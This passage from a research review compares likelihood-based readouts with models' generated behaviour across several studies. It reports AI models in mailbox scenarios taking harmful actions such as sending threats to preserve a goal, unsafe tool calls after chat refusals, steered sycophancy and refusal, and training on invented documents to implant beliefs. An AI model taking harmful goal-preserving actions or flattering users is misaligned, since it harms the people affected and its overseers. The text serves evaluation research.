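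Other models also treat text and tool calls differently. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, both as ordinary chat and with tools available. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call in the matched tool version. Both measures are generation-based, so reading probabilities can't explain the difference. But the prompts also differed, because the tool versions told the model to use particular tools.

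### Facts the model has to find

In the mailbox versions, the model acts over several turns and can read messages, send them or change settings. The harmful-action rate is 0.453 when the messages are already open and a note names the harmful action as the only way to preserve the goal. Without the note, the rate falls to 0.254 because the model has to work out which action would help. When the model also has to find and open the messages itself, the rate is 0.028.

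The model refused in only about 13% of runs with unopened messages, so the 2.8% rate is less reassuring than it looks. The other 84% reached neither resolution. In one of them, the model listed the inbox, opened a single unrelated message and reported that no action was necessary. The model refused more often, in about 33% of runs, when the messages were already open.

Both factors contributed to the fall from 0.254 to 0.028. If only the share of resolved conflicts had fallen, the rate would have been 0.069, and if only the harmful share had fallen, it would have been 0.103. The fall in the harmful share holds for these 94 conflicts, but it is less certain to apply more widely, because the interval includes zero when the researchers allow for a different selection of goals and harms. The harmful share also leaves out 25 of the 94 conflicts, which had no resolved runs with unopened messages.

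The labels are imperfect too. One of the researchers labelled 30 mailbox runs without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 25. They agreed on all 10 runs with unopened messages, but on only 6 of the 10 with open messages and no note. In three of the five disagreements, the model had sent a polite request that the judge counted as a threat. The finding that most runs don't resolve the conflict therefore seems sound, but the exact rate for open messages is less reliable. "Neither" is also a broad label. It could cover both runs in which the model never noticed the conflict and runs in which it noticed and found a harmless way out, and an evaluator would want to distinguish them.

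The same split helps to interpret Command R 7B's results in the tool experiment. Gupta and colleagues recorded an unsafe call on only 11% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of their five models. The rate was low because the model rarely used tools. It called one on only 11% of those requests, and every call was unsafe.

Forcing a choice can also change how well two measures seem to agree. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, then had them choose between actions in dilemmas involving the same values. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation between the value priorities from the two tasks rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could answer "Depends" or "Equal preference" to the abstract questions. Allowing these answers removed comparisons on which the model had no clear preference.

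For many of the models, the correlation fell to near zero or below when they could also answer the dilemmas neutrally. They gave so many neutral answers that the few remaining choices were a poor basis for a ranking. Restricting the options can therefore produce an orderly set of preferences where the model would usually stay neutral if it could.

### Orderly choices that don't affect the work

One-token choices are often consistent. Jaipersaud and Creager asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms would be worse to commit. They gave each goal and harm a score on a single scale. The scores predicted which option the model favoured in 99% of the goal comparisons and 98% of the harm comparisons. An additive model of the two scores also explained 56% of the variation in logit margins for held-out conflicts between a goal and a harm, although the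 earlier comparisons had never set one against the other.

However, consistent choices may not influence other behaviour much. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won.

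Three judge models, which couldn't see the promised outcome, compared pairs of entries. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2% of untied comparisons, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Urging the model to do well produced a win rate of 76.8%, so the judges could detect differences in quality.

This is good evidence that the choices don't act as incentives for better writing, but weaker evidence about actions that resemble the choice itself. A model may consistently choose to save lives in one country over another when allocating money, even if the promise of saving them doesn't improve its essays.

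### Predicting what customers do

Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, compared readouts with shoppers' real decisions. Their models receive a customer's purchase history and an offer, and predict, for example, whether the customer will redeem a coupon. All three authors work at Amity Group's research centre and had previously published the training method for this kind of model. Their commercial setting affects which tasks they study, but their result doesn't obviously favour the product, because it counts against relying on the written explanations that make these models attractive.

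In the "scored" readout, the model answers YES or NO immediately, and the score is the rescaled probability of YES. In the "generated" readout, the model first writes two to four sentences of reasoning. The researchers then add the same request for YES or NO and read the probability of YES in the same way. Both readouts are answer-token probabilities, so the experiment measures the effect of a written rationale and doesn't compare a probability with the answer the model would go on to write.

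They compared the readouts by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen customer who redeemed the coupon has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't. Suppose the scores are 0.9 and 0.4 for two customers who redeemed it, and 0.6 and 0.1 for two who didn't. The customer who redeemed it scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. One AUC point is 0.01.

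The table shows the AUC of the immediate probability minus the AUC after a rationale, in points. All the models are versions of Qwen3.5-27B.

| Further training | Grocery coupons, South-East Asia | Online vouchers, South-East Asia | Grocery campaigns, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.2 | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| Decisions from several tasks | +1.5 | +8.4 | – |
| Invented customer profiles | +9.5 | +14.5 | – |
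| Decisions with rationales | +13.7 | +12.5 | +9.3 |
| Decisions from the US task | – | – | +3.0 |

The immediate probability ranked customers better in 10 of these 11 comparisons, by 1.5 to 14.5 points. Kraisingkorn and colleagues report 12 of 13 because they include two comparisons of a different kind. The first used GPT-5.5, which gave no access to token probabilities, so they compared a percentage it wrote before an explanation with one it wrote after. The earlier percentage was 1.4 points better. The second was on the other task, about customers' reactions to discontinued products. After writing a rationale, the model predicted the same category for all 380 cases, while the immediate probability reached an AUC of 0.766.

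The overall direction is convincing, but some of the individual differences are small. Changing the software moved the AUCs by 0.5 to 2.4 points, about as much as the smallest gaps in the table, though it didn't change any orderings. The researchers use a significance test that treats the comparisons as independent, even though the models share a starting point and several share training data. They suggest that the untuned model reversed the result on grocery coupons because it had the least to lose by writing a rationale first. This seems doubtful, since the same model did better without a rationale on the other two tasks.

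The rationales apparently lost useful information. On the grocery coupons, the best predictor was how often a customer had redeemed coupons before. For the model trained with rationales, this frequency had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the immediate score but only 0.31 with the score after the model wrote a rationale. Only 17% of the rationales mentioned it. Adding an empty or neutral block of reasoning left the AUC almost unchanged, so the content of the rationales mattered more than their format. Averaging over three rationales recovered only 28% of the gap.

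Better ranking did not mean more accurate probabilities. For the model trained on several tasks, the immediate probability of redeeming a grocery coupon averaged 76%, although only 20% of customers redeemed one. After a rationale, the average was 21%. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and an outcome of 0 or 1, improved from 0.469 to 0.219. Predicting 20% for everyone would give a better score of 0.16.

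On other tasks, writing before answering can help or hurt, so the retail result may not apply elsewhere. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025), a study of models that score how relevant a passage is to a search query, found that reasoning first consistently reduced accuracy, partly because the models became worse at recognising partial relevance. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), asking for two to four sentences before a single probability estimate gave the highest AUC, about 0.92.

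### When the reading carries over

The two main studies compare a one-token choice with different outcomes. Jaipersaud and Creager use the model's own actions, while Kraisingkorn and colleagues use the actions of customers. If a deployed model writes a rationale before deciding, the probability read after the rationale predicts the model's behaviour better, even if the probability read before any rationale predicts customers' behaviour better.

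In both studies, though, the one-token reading was more useful for ordering cases than for estimating a rate. In one, a fictional story greatly reduced the probability of the harmful letter but mostly preserved the order of the conflicts. In the other, the immediate probabilities ranked shoppers fairly well but overestimated coupon use almost fourfold. An evaluator could use these readings to choose cases for closer testing, then sample complete responses to measure how often the behaviour occurs.

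The studies also suggest that a choice read from one token best predicts what the model does when it acts immediately after the token, with the same facts and options available. In the two-stage experiment, only a short instruction separated the letter from the tool call. By contrast, a few sentences of rationale changed the ranking of shoppers, and most conflicts remained unresolved when the mailbox was full of unopened messages.

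Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* how a one-token reading changes as the model reasons. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key and reach a goal. At many points in its reasoning, they forced an immediate choice among the four directions and recorded the probabilities. The direction the model eventually took had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the chance level of 0.25, and 0.92 in the final quarter. At the last point they checked, the most probable direction matched the actual move in all 1,276 decisions.

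The model typically settled on a direction about halfway through its reasoning, after changing its top choice six times on average. Okcu and colleagues define settling as the point after which the top choice never changes again, so they can identify it only once the model has finished reasoning. An evaluator therefore can't use it to stop early and avoid generating the second half.

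## Can training or steering change one measure and not the other?

Most of the studies so far measured models without changing them. Researchers also change models on purpose and check whether the behaviour changes too. For this, the two measures can give different levels as long as they move together. But in several experiments, an intervention made a supplied answer more probable without changing what the model wrote, or changed what it wrote without changing the score.

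### Steering in multiple choice and in open text

In activation steering, researchers compute a direction from contrasting examples, usually the average difference between a model's internal activations on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that don't. They then add this direction to the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. The most common version, contrastive activation addition (CAA), usually uses multiple-choice questions with an answer letter attached as its examples. Many evaluations of CAA use the same kind of question.

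Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, gave an early example of a steered model whose answer depended on whether the prompt listed the options. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, and asked whether it authorised a change that would make it speak more formally. The steered model chose "yes" when the prompt listed a "yes" and a "no" option, but without the options it replied that it could not change its speech patterns without proper authorisation.

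Pres and colleagues argue that reading a single reply from a steered model can also mislead evaluators. They give an example of steering towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards. The prompt offered a new car now or a better one in a year, and began the answer with "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The steered model continued with "latter option", so the steering seemed to have failed, but "immediate" was as probable as "latter", at 0.39 each. The short-sighted words among the ten most probable had a total probability of about 0.56, so sampling would have produced a short-sighted continuation more often than not. None of the unsteered model's ten most probable words was clearly short-sighted.

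They therefore recommend comparing the likelihoods of open-ended responses. For each behaviour they tested, they took 50 questions without answer options and had GPT-4 write one reply that showed the behaviour and one that showed the opposite. They then calculated how much steering raised the likelihood of the wanted replies and lowered that of the unwanted ones. They focused on the replies for which the unsteered model's preference was weakest, because steering can do little where a model already prefers the right answer.

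Inference-time intervention (ITI), which adjusts selected parts of the network, raised the rescaled log-likelihood of truthful replies by 0.08 and lowered that of untruthful replies by 0.08. Steering towards myopia lowered the figure for unwanted replies by 0.05, but it also lowered the figure for wanted replies by 0.02. Keeping the two figures separate showed that both kinds of reply had become less likely, whereas a single score for the gap between them would have shown only a modest success.

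This method removes the answer letters but still relies on supplied text, and Pres and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's replies may not suit a test of Llama 2. If steering makes a model express short-sighted preferences in its own words, GPT-4's wording could become less probable even though the steering worked. The likelihoods alone can't rule out this explanation for the myopia result.

### Following the letter instead of the meaning

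One reason steering may work only in multiple choice is that the direction contains information about the answer letters. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this by computing a direction, keeping it fixed, and changing only what the letters stood for.

Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviour in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. They computed directions from one label to another in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, always with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then tested each direction under all six assignments of labels to letters. The table shows one of the five new assignments.

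| Letter | Meaning when they computed the direction | Meaning in the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | taboo | expected |
| B | normal | taboo |
| C | expected | normal |

If the direction from taboo to expected follows meaning, it should now favour A over B, because A means "expected" and B means "taboo". If it follows letters, it should still favour C over A, although C now means "normal".

When the letters' meanings were reassigned, steering raised the original target letter relative to the original starting letter by an average of 3.00 nats across the four models and three pairs of labels, which multiplies the odds by about 20. The letter that now had the target meaning fell by 0.33 nats relative to the letter that now had the starting meaning. Both figures are net of the effect of random directions of the same length. With the original assignment, the original target letter is also the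 letter with the target meaning, so the two effects are the same, and the gain was 4.63 nats. An evaluator who tested only that assignment would have reported a large shift towards the intended judgement.

But some of the effect followed the meaning. If steering had acted only on the letters and left the third letter halfway between the other two, the second figure would have been about −1.5 instead of −0.33. Across the five new assignments, the letter effect ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 nats and the meaning effect from −0.97 to 2.18.

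In the original prompts, A always came first and C last, so the direction might have depended on position in the list. Gao and colleagues checked this by shuffling the rows and replacing the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect mostly depended on each symbol's place in the alphabet or number sequence rather than its row, but it was weaker with the new symbols. In Gemma 2 9B, it dropped from 3.36 nats with A, B and C to 0.28 with X, Y and Z. Much of the gain therefore seems to depend on the particular letters in the original examples.

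They also identified a small set of internal directions to which the choice among A, B and C is most sensitive. The component of the steering direction within this set accounted for only 15.4% of the steering direction's squared length but preserved 96.3% of the letter effect.

Computing the direction at an earlier point, before the model had read the question and options, almost eliminated the letter effect, but the meaning effect was small at both points. Averaging the directions from all six assignments worked better. The gain with the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26 nats, while the gain when the model answered in words such as "taboo" rose from 2.85 to 3.91. Anyone who builds a steering direction from multiple-choice examples can use this remedy, though Mistral 7B still followed the letters slightly more than the meaning.

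The problem does not always occur. Qwen2.5 7B followed the meaning more than the letter once the researchers also varied the rows and symbols. On Social Chemistry 101, a set of actions labelled bad, OK or good, the average over the four models favoured the meaning under all five new assignments. But that experiment also used different layers and steering strengths, so we can't attribute the difference to the task alone.

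The models were also fairly poor at NormBank without steering, scoring 47% to 51% where guessing would give 33%. But the result was much the same for the 309 pairs of situations that models classified correctly under all six assignments, which suggests that they did not fall back on letters simply because they did not understand the labels.

### Refusal and sycophancy move in opposite ways

Gao and colleagues then compared multiple-choice scores with written replies, using published CAA directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in two Llama 2 chat models. The multiple-choice score is the change in the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answer letters. Three judge models rated each written reply from 0 to 10 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, and the researchers took the median. The two scales aren't comparable, so the table is mainly useful for the direction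 of each change.

| Behaviour | Model size | Change in A/B score | Change in rating of written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |

Steering towards refusal greatly increased the models' preference for the refusing option, but they did not refuse more in their own replies. Steering towards sycophancy did not raise the A/B score, but it made the replies more sycophantic. Of the six changes in written replies, only those for hallucination in the larger model and sycophancy in the smaller one are clearly different from zero, so the sycophancy result comes mostly from the smaller model.

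The judges' ratings seem reliable. Two people rated 180 of the replies without knowing which came from a steered model, and their final scores correlated at 0.93 with the judges'.

A preference for the letter A or B can't explain the refusal result. When the researchers swapped the two options, the effect on refusal and hallucination was 0.94 to 1.10 times as large as before. These directions favoured the option that refused, whichever letter it had, but the written replies still didn't change. Removing letter artefacts is therefore not enough to make a multiple-choice score predict open text.

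The open-ended prompts may have left little room for refusal to increase. One of the three judges recorded an average change of exactly zero with no uncertainty, as would happen if steering never changed which requests the models refused. The steering was also twice as strong in the open-ended test as in the multiple-choice one. This makes the lack of extra refusals more striking, but it leaves open whether the multiple-choice sycophancy score would have risen at the higher strength.

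Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similar split in four models, three of them newer than Llama 2. Raj chose the layer and strength of each intervention by its effect on two-option questions, while limiting how much accuracy the model could lose on three standard benchmarks. Raj then fixed the interventions before the models answered 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. A judge model rated the replies from 0 to 4.

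For sycophancy, the average rating was 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 when Raj steered against it, but steering towards it gave 2.51, slightly below the unsteered level. For hallucination, steering in either direction gave about 2.08, compared with 1.86 without steering. So an intervention that moves the choice between two answers in either direction can have the same effect on open text in both directions.

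Another result from Raj may help explain why the increase in sycophancy in the Llama 2 experiment did not show up in multiple choice. In a separate test, which used sycophancy directions built from one subject area at a time, steering towards sycophancy raised the probability of the sycophantic option by at most three percentage points on questions from the same area, while steering against it lowered the probability by up to 26 points. The two-option questions may be poor at detecting increases in sycophancy, perhaps because the models already favoured the agreeing option on many of them.

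The open-ended test also revealed a failure that a one-letter answer can't show. In some conditions, steered versions of Llama 3.1 8B kept writing until the 4,096-token limit. They did this on 7 of 24 prompts when steered against refusal and 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj excluded these prompts, so the ratings cover only replies that finished within the limit. No human raters checked the judge's scores in this study.

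The choice of measure can also affect which steering method looks best. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared CAA, ITI and two other methods on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. CAA gave the target answer the highest average probability on all seven behaviours in multiple choice, but ITI did better in open text on three of them: corrigibility, survival instinct and wealth seeking.

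The contrast was largest for corrigibility. On the multiple-choice questions, the average probability of the corrigible option was 85.7% with CAA and 79.5% with ITI. GPT-4 rated the open-text replies from 1 to 10, and the difference between steering towards and against corrigibility was 2.28 points with CAA and 7.58 with ITI. An evaluator who used only the multiple-choice results would have chosen CAA, which changed the written replies much less.

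However, Im and Li changed more than the measure. For open text, they built new directions from full answers instead of letters and used a fixed strength, whereas in multiple choice they had picked the best strength for each method. The reversal may come from either change. Their refusal results do fit the other two studies, since CAA brought the probability of the refusing option to 87.5% but produced a difference of only 0.4 points in open text. The three studies share data and some models, so they are not independent confirmations.

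### Instilled beliefs

Training can also change what a model appears to believe. In Nutter and colleagues' experiments with invented documents, option mass was often low, and using sampled replies instead of rescaled probabilities changed the estimated size of the training effects.

Before training, Qwen3-14B gave the invented companies and AI systems described in the documents an average rescaled probability of 17.0% of being real. After ordinary training on the documents, this rose to 94.1%. The share of sampled replies that called them real rose from 0% to 98.2%. Training therefore raised the first measure by 77 percentage points and the second by 98, although these figures come from only five names.

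The study's main purpose was to compare ordinary training with grafting. Ordinary training fine-tunes the instruction-tuned model on the documents. Grafting trains the base model on them instead, then adds the resulting change in weights to the instruction-tuned model. The researchers wanted the model to accept what the documents described without also starting to believe in unrelated made-up things.

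They measured this side effect by how well a model still distinguished real things from unreal ones. For Qwen3-14B, the gap between real and made-up things was wider after grafting than after ordinary training, by 36.5 points when measured with probabilities and 47.1 points when measured with samples. For Llama-3.3-70B, grafting's advantage in distinguishing real things from well-known fiction was 33.8 points with probabilities and 15.8 with samples. Using samples instead of probabilities increased grafting's advantage by almost a third in the first comparison and reduced it by more than half in the second. Someone deciding whether this benefit justifies switching to grafting could reach different decisions depending on the measure.

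The study also tested whether the models behaved as the documents described, for example by promoting themselves or showing concern for animal welfare. The models replied to 200 requests designed to bring out the behaviour, and a judge answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply. In Llama-3.3-70B, grafting produced slightly stronger belief in the invented things than ordinary training did (97.8% against 94.8%). However, the grafted model scored only 42.5 out of 100 for behaviour, compared with 74.6 for the ordinarily trained model and 27.2 for the unmodified one.

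Part of this difference must arise because one test measures whether the model accepts that a company exists, while the other measures whether it acts like the AI system that company supposedly built. Even so, the result is a clear reason not to use the probability of a fact as a substitute for measuring the behaviour the fact was supposed to produce. The gap in behaviour fell to about 2 points after later training on conversations.

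### A questionnaire with fixed replies

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten instruction-tuned models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version of a model was trained on about 340 reactions written from one of six beliefs about itself: that it is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The study's main test involved no generated text.

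The test was a questionnaire of 96 situations written by clinicians, each with six supplied replies, one for each belief. The reply with the highest log-likelihood per token counted as the model's choice. Wu and colleagues focused on questions unlike those in the training data, such as how the model would cope with an event or explain it. On these questions, the share of choices that matched the trained belief rose from an average of 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, depending on the model.

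Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce the shift. Replies that resembled the training text shifted more, but even the third of questions with the least resemblance shifted by 15 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The models had therefore learned more than phrases to repeat.

The questionnaire doesn't test whether a trained model would express the belief when it responds to the same situations in its own words. All six replies may be improbable, in which case their order shows little about what the model would write. Counting only the top reply also hides how far it leads the others. If two replies are nearly tied for the top, a slight change in probability can switch the choice, while a much larger change may not switch it where the gap is wide.

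For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also subtracted each reply's score after a neutral opening, much as Holtzman and colleagues corrected for generally probable answers. The shift fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Training had therefore mostly made certain replies more probable regardless of the situation. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a belief that doesn't depend on the situation. It could also be a general preference for a certain kind of sentence, and scoring fixed replies does not distinguish the two well.

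The paper also reports two tests outside the questionnaire. On factual questions that both versions of a model could answer correctly, the version trained to seem incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the version trained to seem capable. On free-form questions that test for broader misbehaviour, at most 0.1% of the trained models' answers were misaligned. The first result makes it more plausible that the training changed more than how the models rank supplied replies, but neither test shows how the models would respond to the 96 situations.

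Researchers could check this directly by sampling replies to those situations before and after training and having raters identify the belief each one expresses, without knowing which model wrote it. Nine clinically trained raters identified the intended belief in 79.5% of the supplied replies, compared with 16.7% by chance, so people can do this reasonably well. Sampled replies might be harder to classify, because nobody wrote them to express exactly one belief.

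### Changes too small to see in a sample

Sometimes the two measures appear to disagree only because one is much more sensitive. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained two small models to write lists of invented syllables or numbers, which another model scored. They had instructed or trained the scoring model to favour one animal. The small models never saw the animal's name, but many of the trained copies shifted slightly towards it.

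To measure the shift, they trained the same small model twice, once for each favourite animal, and compared the log-probabilities of the two animals' names on 40 questions. The shift was statistically established in 17 of 46 combinations of model, animals and training set-up. In one of the largest shifts, with sloths and lemurs, the ratio between the probabilities of the two names differed by a factor of about 1.18 between the two runs, but the measure of which animal the model named in sampled answers changed by only 0.0015.

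The two results are compatible. Suppose a model names a sloth in 1% of its answers and training raises this to 1.18%. An evaluator would need about 27,000 answers from each version for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The log-probabilities show the same change without sampling noise, so they are better for detecting whether training had an effect, but the sampled answers give a better idea of whether a user would notice.

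### Removed knowledge

A small probability matters more when the answer is something the model was supposed to forget. Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular information from a model, such as private data. Evaluators have often tested whether it worked with greedy decoding, which gives a single answer to each question. Scholten and colleagues argued in 2024 that this can make unlearning look successful when the model still produces the information in some sampled answers. *Leak@k*, a 2025 paper, introduced a measure of this problem.

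Leak@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers reveals the information. If the samples are independent and each reveals it with probability p, then

leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p = 0.02, the chance that at least one sample reveals the information is 2% for one sample, 18% for ten, and about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) for a hundred. Greedy decoding could still produce the same harmless sentence every time.

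The formula applies to one question at a time, so an evaluator should calculate leak@k for each question and then average the results. Suppose a model leaks the answer to one question in 50 every time and never leaks the others. Its average leak rate per sample is also 2%, but its average leak@100 is 2% instead of 87%.

Greedy decoding and sampling are both generation-based, so this contrast comes from the decoding settings and isn't a disagreement between likelihoods and generated text. To check likelihoods, the evaluator has to supply the removed answer and calculate its probability separately. If the greedy answer doesn't reveal the information but a complete answer that does has a probability of 0.02 at temperature 1, the evaluator can work out without sampling that a hundred attempts would produce that answer at least once with a probability of about 0.87.

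A low likelihood for one wording of an answer does not show that the model is unlikely to give that answer. Suppose unlearning reduces the probability of one wording from 0.30 to 0.001 but leaves another at 0.02. An evaluator who scores only the first wording would estimate a 10% chance of at least one leak in a hundred samples, when the true chance is at least 88%. Such an underestimate is especially likely if the evaluator scores the same sentences that the unlearning procedure trained the model to avoid.

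## What does low loss on examples of a behaviour show?

A model's loss on examples of a behaviour depends on how the examples are worded as well as on how often the model shows the behaviour, and the wording often matters more. An evaluator might collect many examples because scoring a single wording of an answer can mislead. The collection can even define the behaviour, so that a model counts as sycophantic to the extent that its loss on a set of sycophantic replies is low, which can be measured without sampling or a judge.

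Researchers already use loss on examples of a behaviour, most often as a training objective. When Wu and colleagues trained models on reactions that expressed a belief, they minimised the loss on those reactions and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out situations. They also used fixed replies for evaluation, in a questionnaire.

Researchers also use loss as a proxy for behaviour in data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model does. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the summed loss on a fixed test set as one way to specify the behaviour, but later criticise this approach. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, call loss the common default and point out that researchers often don't examine whether it captures the behaviour they care about.

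### Three parts of the loss

Take a single prompt, and let S again be the set of all responses that show the behaviour. The behaviour posterior is the model's own distribution over responses, restricted to those in S. For a response y in S, it is

p_S(y) = p(y) / p(S).

It describes how the model shows the behaviour when it does so. Multiplying both sides by p(S) and taking negative logarithms gives

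−ln p(y) = −ln p(S) − ln p_S(y).

Now let q be the distribution of the example responses, all of which lie in S. The expected loss is the average of −ln p(y) over q. The term −ln p(S) is the same for every response, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The other term splits in two:

−ln p_S(y) = −ln q(y) + ln [q(y) / p_S(y)].

The average of −ln q(y) over q is the entropy of the examples, H(q). The average of the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the examples to the behaviour posterior, KL(q ‖ p_S). Therefore

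expected loss = −ln p(S) + H(q) + KL(q ‖ p_S).

This is an elementary consequence of the definitions and holds for any model. It does require complete replies, including the end-of-reply marker.

The term −ln p(S) measures how rare the behaviour is. It is 0 if the model always shows the behaviour, 2.3 nats at a rate of 10%, and 4.6 nats at 1%. The entropy measures how varied the examples are. It doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels when an evaluator compares models on the same examples. The divergence measures how much the examples differ from the model's own instances of the behaviour. It is zero if the two have the same distribution, and it grows when the examples use wording that the model rarely produces even when it shows the behaviour.

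Suppose a model has only three ways of agreeing that Sydney is the capital, and the evaluator's examples use two of them equally often:

| Reply | Probability | Share of the model's agreeing replies | Share of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "That's right." | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| "Correct!" | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The behaviour rate is 0.10, so the rarity term is −ln 0.10, or 2.30 nats. The entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, and the mismatch is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.06. The three terms add up to 4.06 nats, which is also the average of −ln 0.03 and −ln 0.01.

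With longer replies, the mismatch can be far larger than the rarity term. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured both for replies of up to 50 tokens by Qwen3.5-0.8B. In one task, the behaviour was swearing when asked what "get sandbagged" means. The model did this in about 6 of every 100,000 replies, which gives a rarity term of 9.8 nats. The mismatch was 25.2 nats when the model swore under a system prompt chosen to bring out swearing, 47.3 nats when the researchers steered its activations, and 4.3 nats when they fine-tuned it on its own swearing replies.

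The published samples suggest why. The model's own swearing reply still included an attempt to define the phrase, while the prompted one opened with an insult and the steered one was mostly gibberish. Divergence also adds up over tokens, so longer replies tend to have larger mismatches.

### How loss can reverse a ranking

Suppose an evaluator compares two models on the same sycophantic replies. Model A agrees with false claims ten times as often as model B, but in a style quite unlike the examples. The table omits the entropy because it is the same for both models.

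| Model | Behaviour rate | −ln p(S) | Mismatch | Loss without H(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2.3 | 12 | 14.3 |
| B | 1% | 4.6 | 5 | 9.6 |

B has the lower loss, so an evaluator who defined sycophancy by loss would conclude that B is more sycophantic. In general, the ranking is wrong whenever A's mismatch exceeds B's by more than the logarithm of the ratio of A's rate to B's. If A's rate is ten times B's, a difference of 2.3 nats is enough, which is only 0.023 nats per token over a 100-token reply. A single word could also produce this difference. For example, if the examples open with "Absolutely", B might use that opening in 30% of its agreeing replies and A in 3%.

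Averaging the loss over several prompts can reverse a ranking even when there is no mismatch. Suppose model C agrees with one false claim in half of its replies and with another in 1 of every 10,000, while model D agrees with each claim in 5% of its replies. C's average rate is about 25%, five times D's. But the rarity term averages 4.95 nats for C and 3.00 for D, so D has the lower loss if their replies otherwise match the examples equally well. This happens because the loss averages logarithms, which gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the behaviour is very rare.

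Low loss does guarantee a minimum behaviour rate. Because the entropy and the mismatch can't be negative, the rate is at least e to the power of minus the loss. If the loss is 3 nats per reply, the model must show the behaviour at least about 5% of the time. For replies of ordinary length, this minimum is usually too low to be useful. Even after subtracting the entropy from the loss, which raises the minimum, it is only 0.00006% for A and 0.007% for B. High loss doesn't guarantee a low rate, because a large mismatch can produce high loss at any rate below 100%.

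### What paired examples cancel

An evaluator can try to remove the mismatch by pairing each example with a second reply to the same prompt, one that does not show the behaviour. The margin for each pair is the log-probability of the example minus that of its partner. As *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) explains, a margin of zero means that the model gives both replies the same probability, and a margin of ln 2 means that it gives the example twice the probability of its partner.

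Applying the decomposition to both sides shows what the average margin measures. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the distributions of the two kinds of reply, and let KL⁺ and KL⁻ be their mismatches with the model's own replies of each kind. Then

average margin = ln [p(S) / (1 − p(S))] − [H(q⁺) − H(q⁻)] − [KL⁺ − KL⁻].

The first term is the log-odds of the behaviour, which the evaluator wants to measure. The difference in entropy is the same for every model. Any mismatch that affects both replies equally, such as stiff phrasing or unusual spelling, cancels out. The remaining error is the mismatch between the examples and the way the model shows the behaviour, minus the mismatch between their partners and the way it avoids the behaviour.

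The log-odds are −2.2 for model A and −4.6 for model B. Suppose the partner replies have a mismatch of 11 nats in A and 5 in B. Without the entropy terms, the average margins are −2.2 − (12 − 11) = −3.2 for A and −4.6 for B, so A correctly ranks as more sycophantic. But if A corrects people in a style close to that of the partner replies, and the mismatch is only 6 nats, its margin is −8.2 and it again wrongly ranks below B. Pairing therefore works best when a model agrees and disagrees in similar styles.

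*Pairwise Reference Alignment* also warns that margins can be sensitive to length, rare tokens and very improbable replies, and that a few extreme values may dominate. Counting how often the margin is positive limits the effect of extreme values but discards the strength of the preference. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured this frequency for models trained to write replies that people prefer. Most gave the preferred reply the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. On one dataset, Llama 2 7B Chat did so in 40% of pairs by total probability and 53% after correcting for length.

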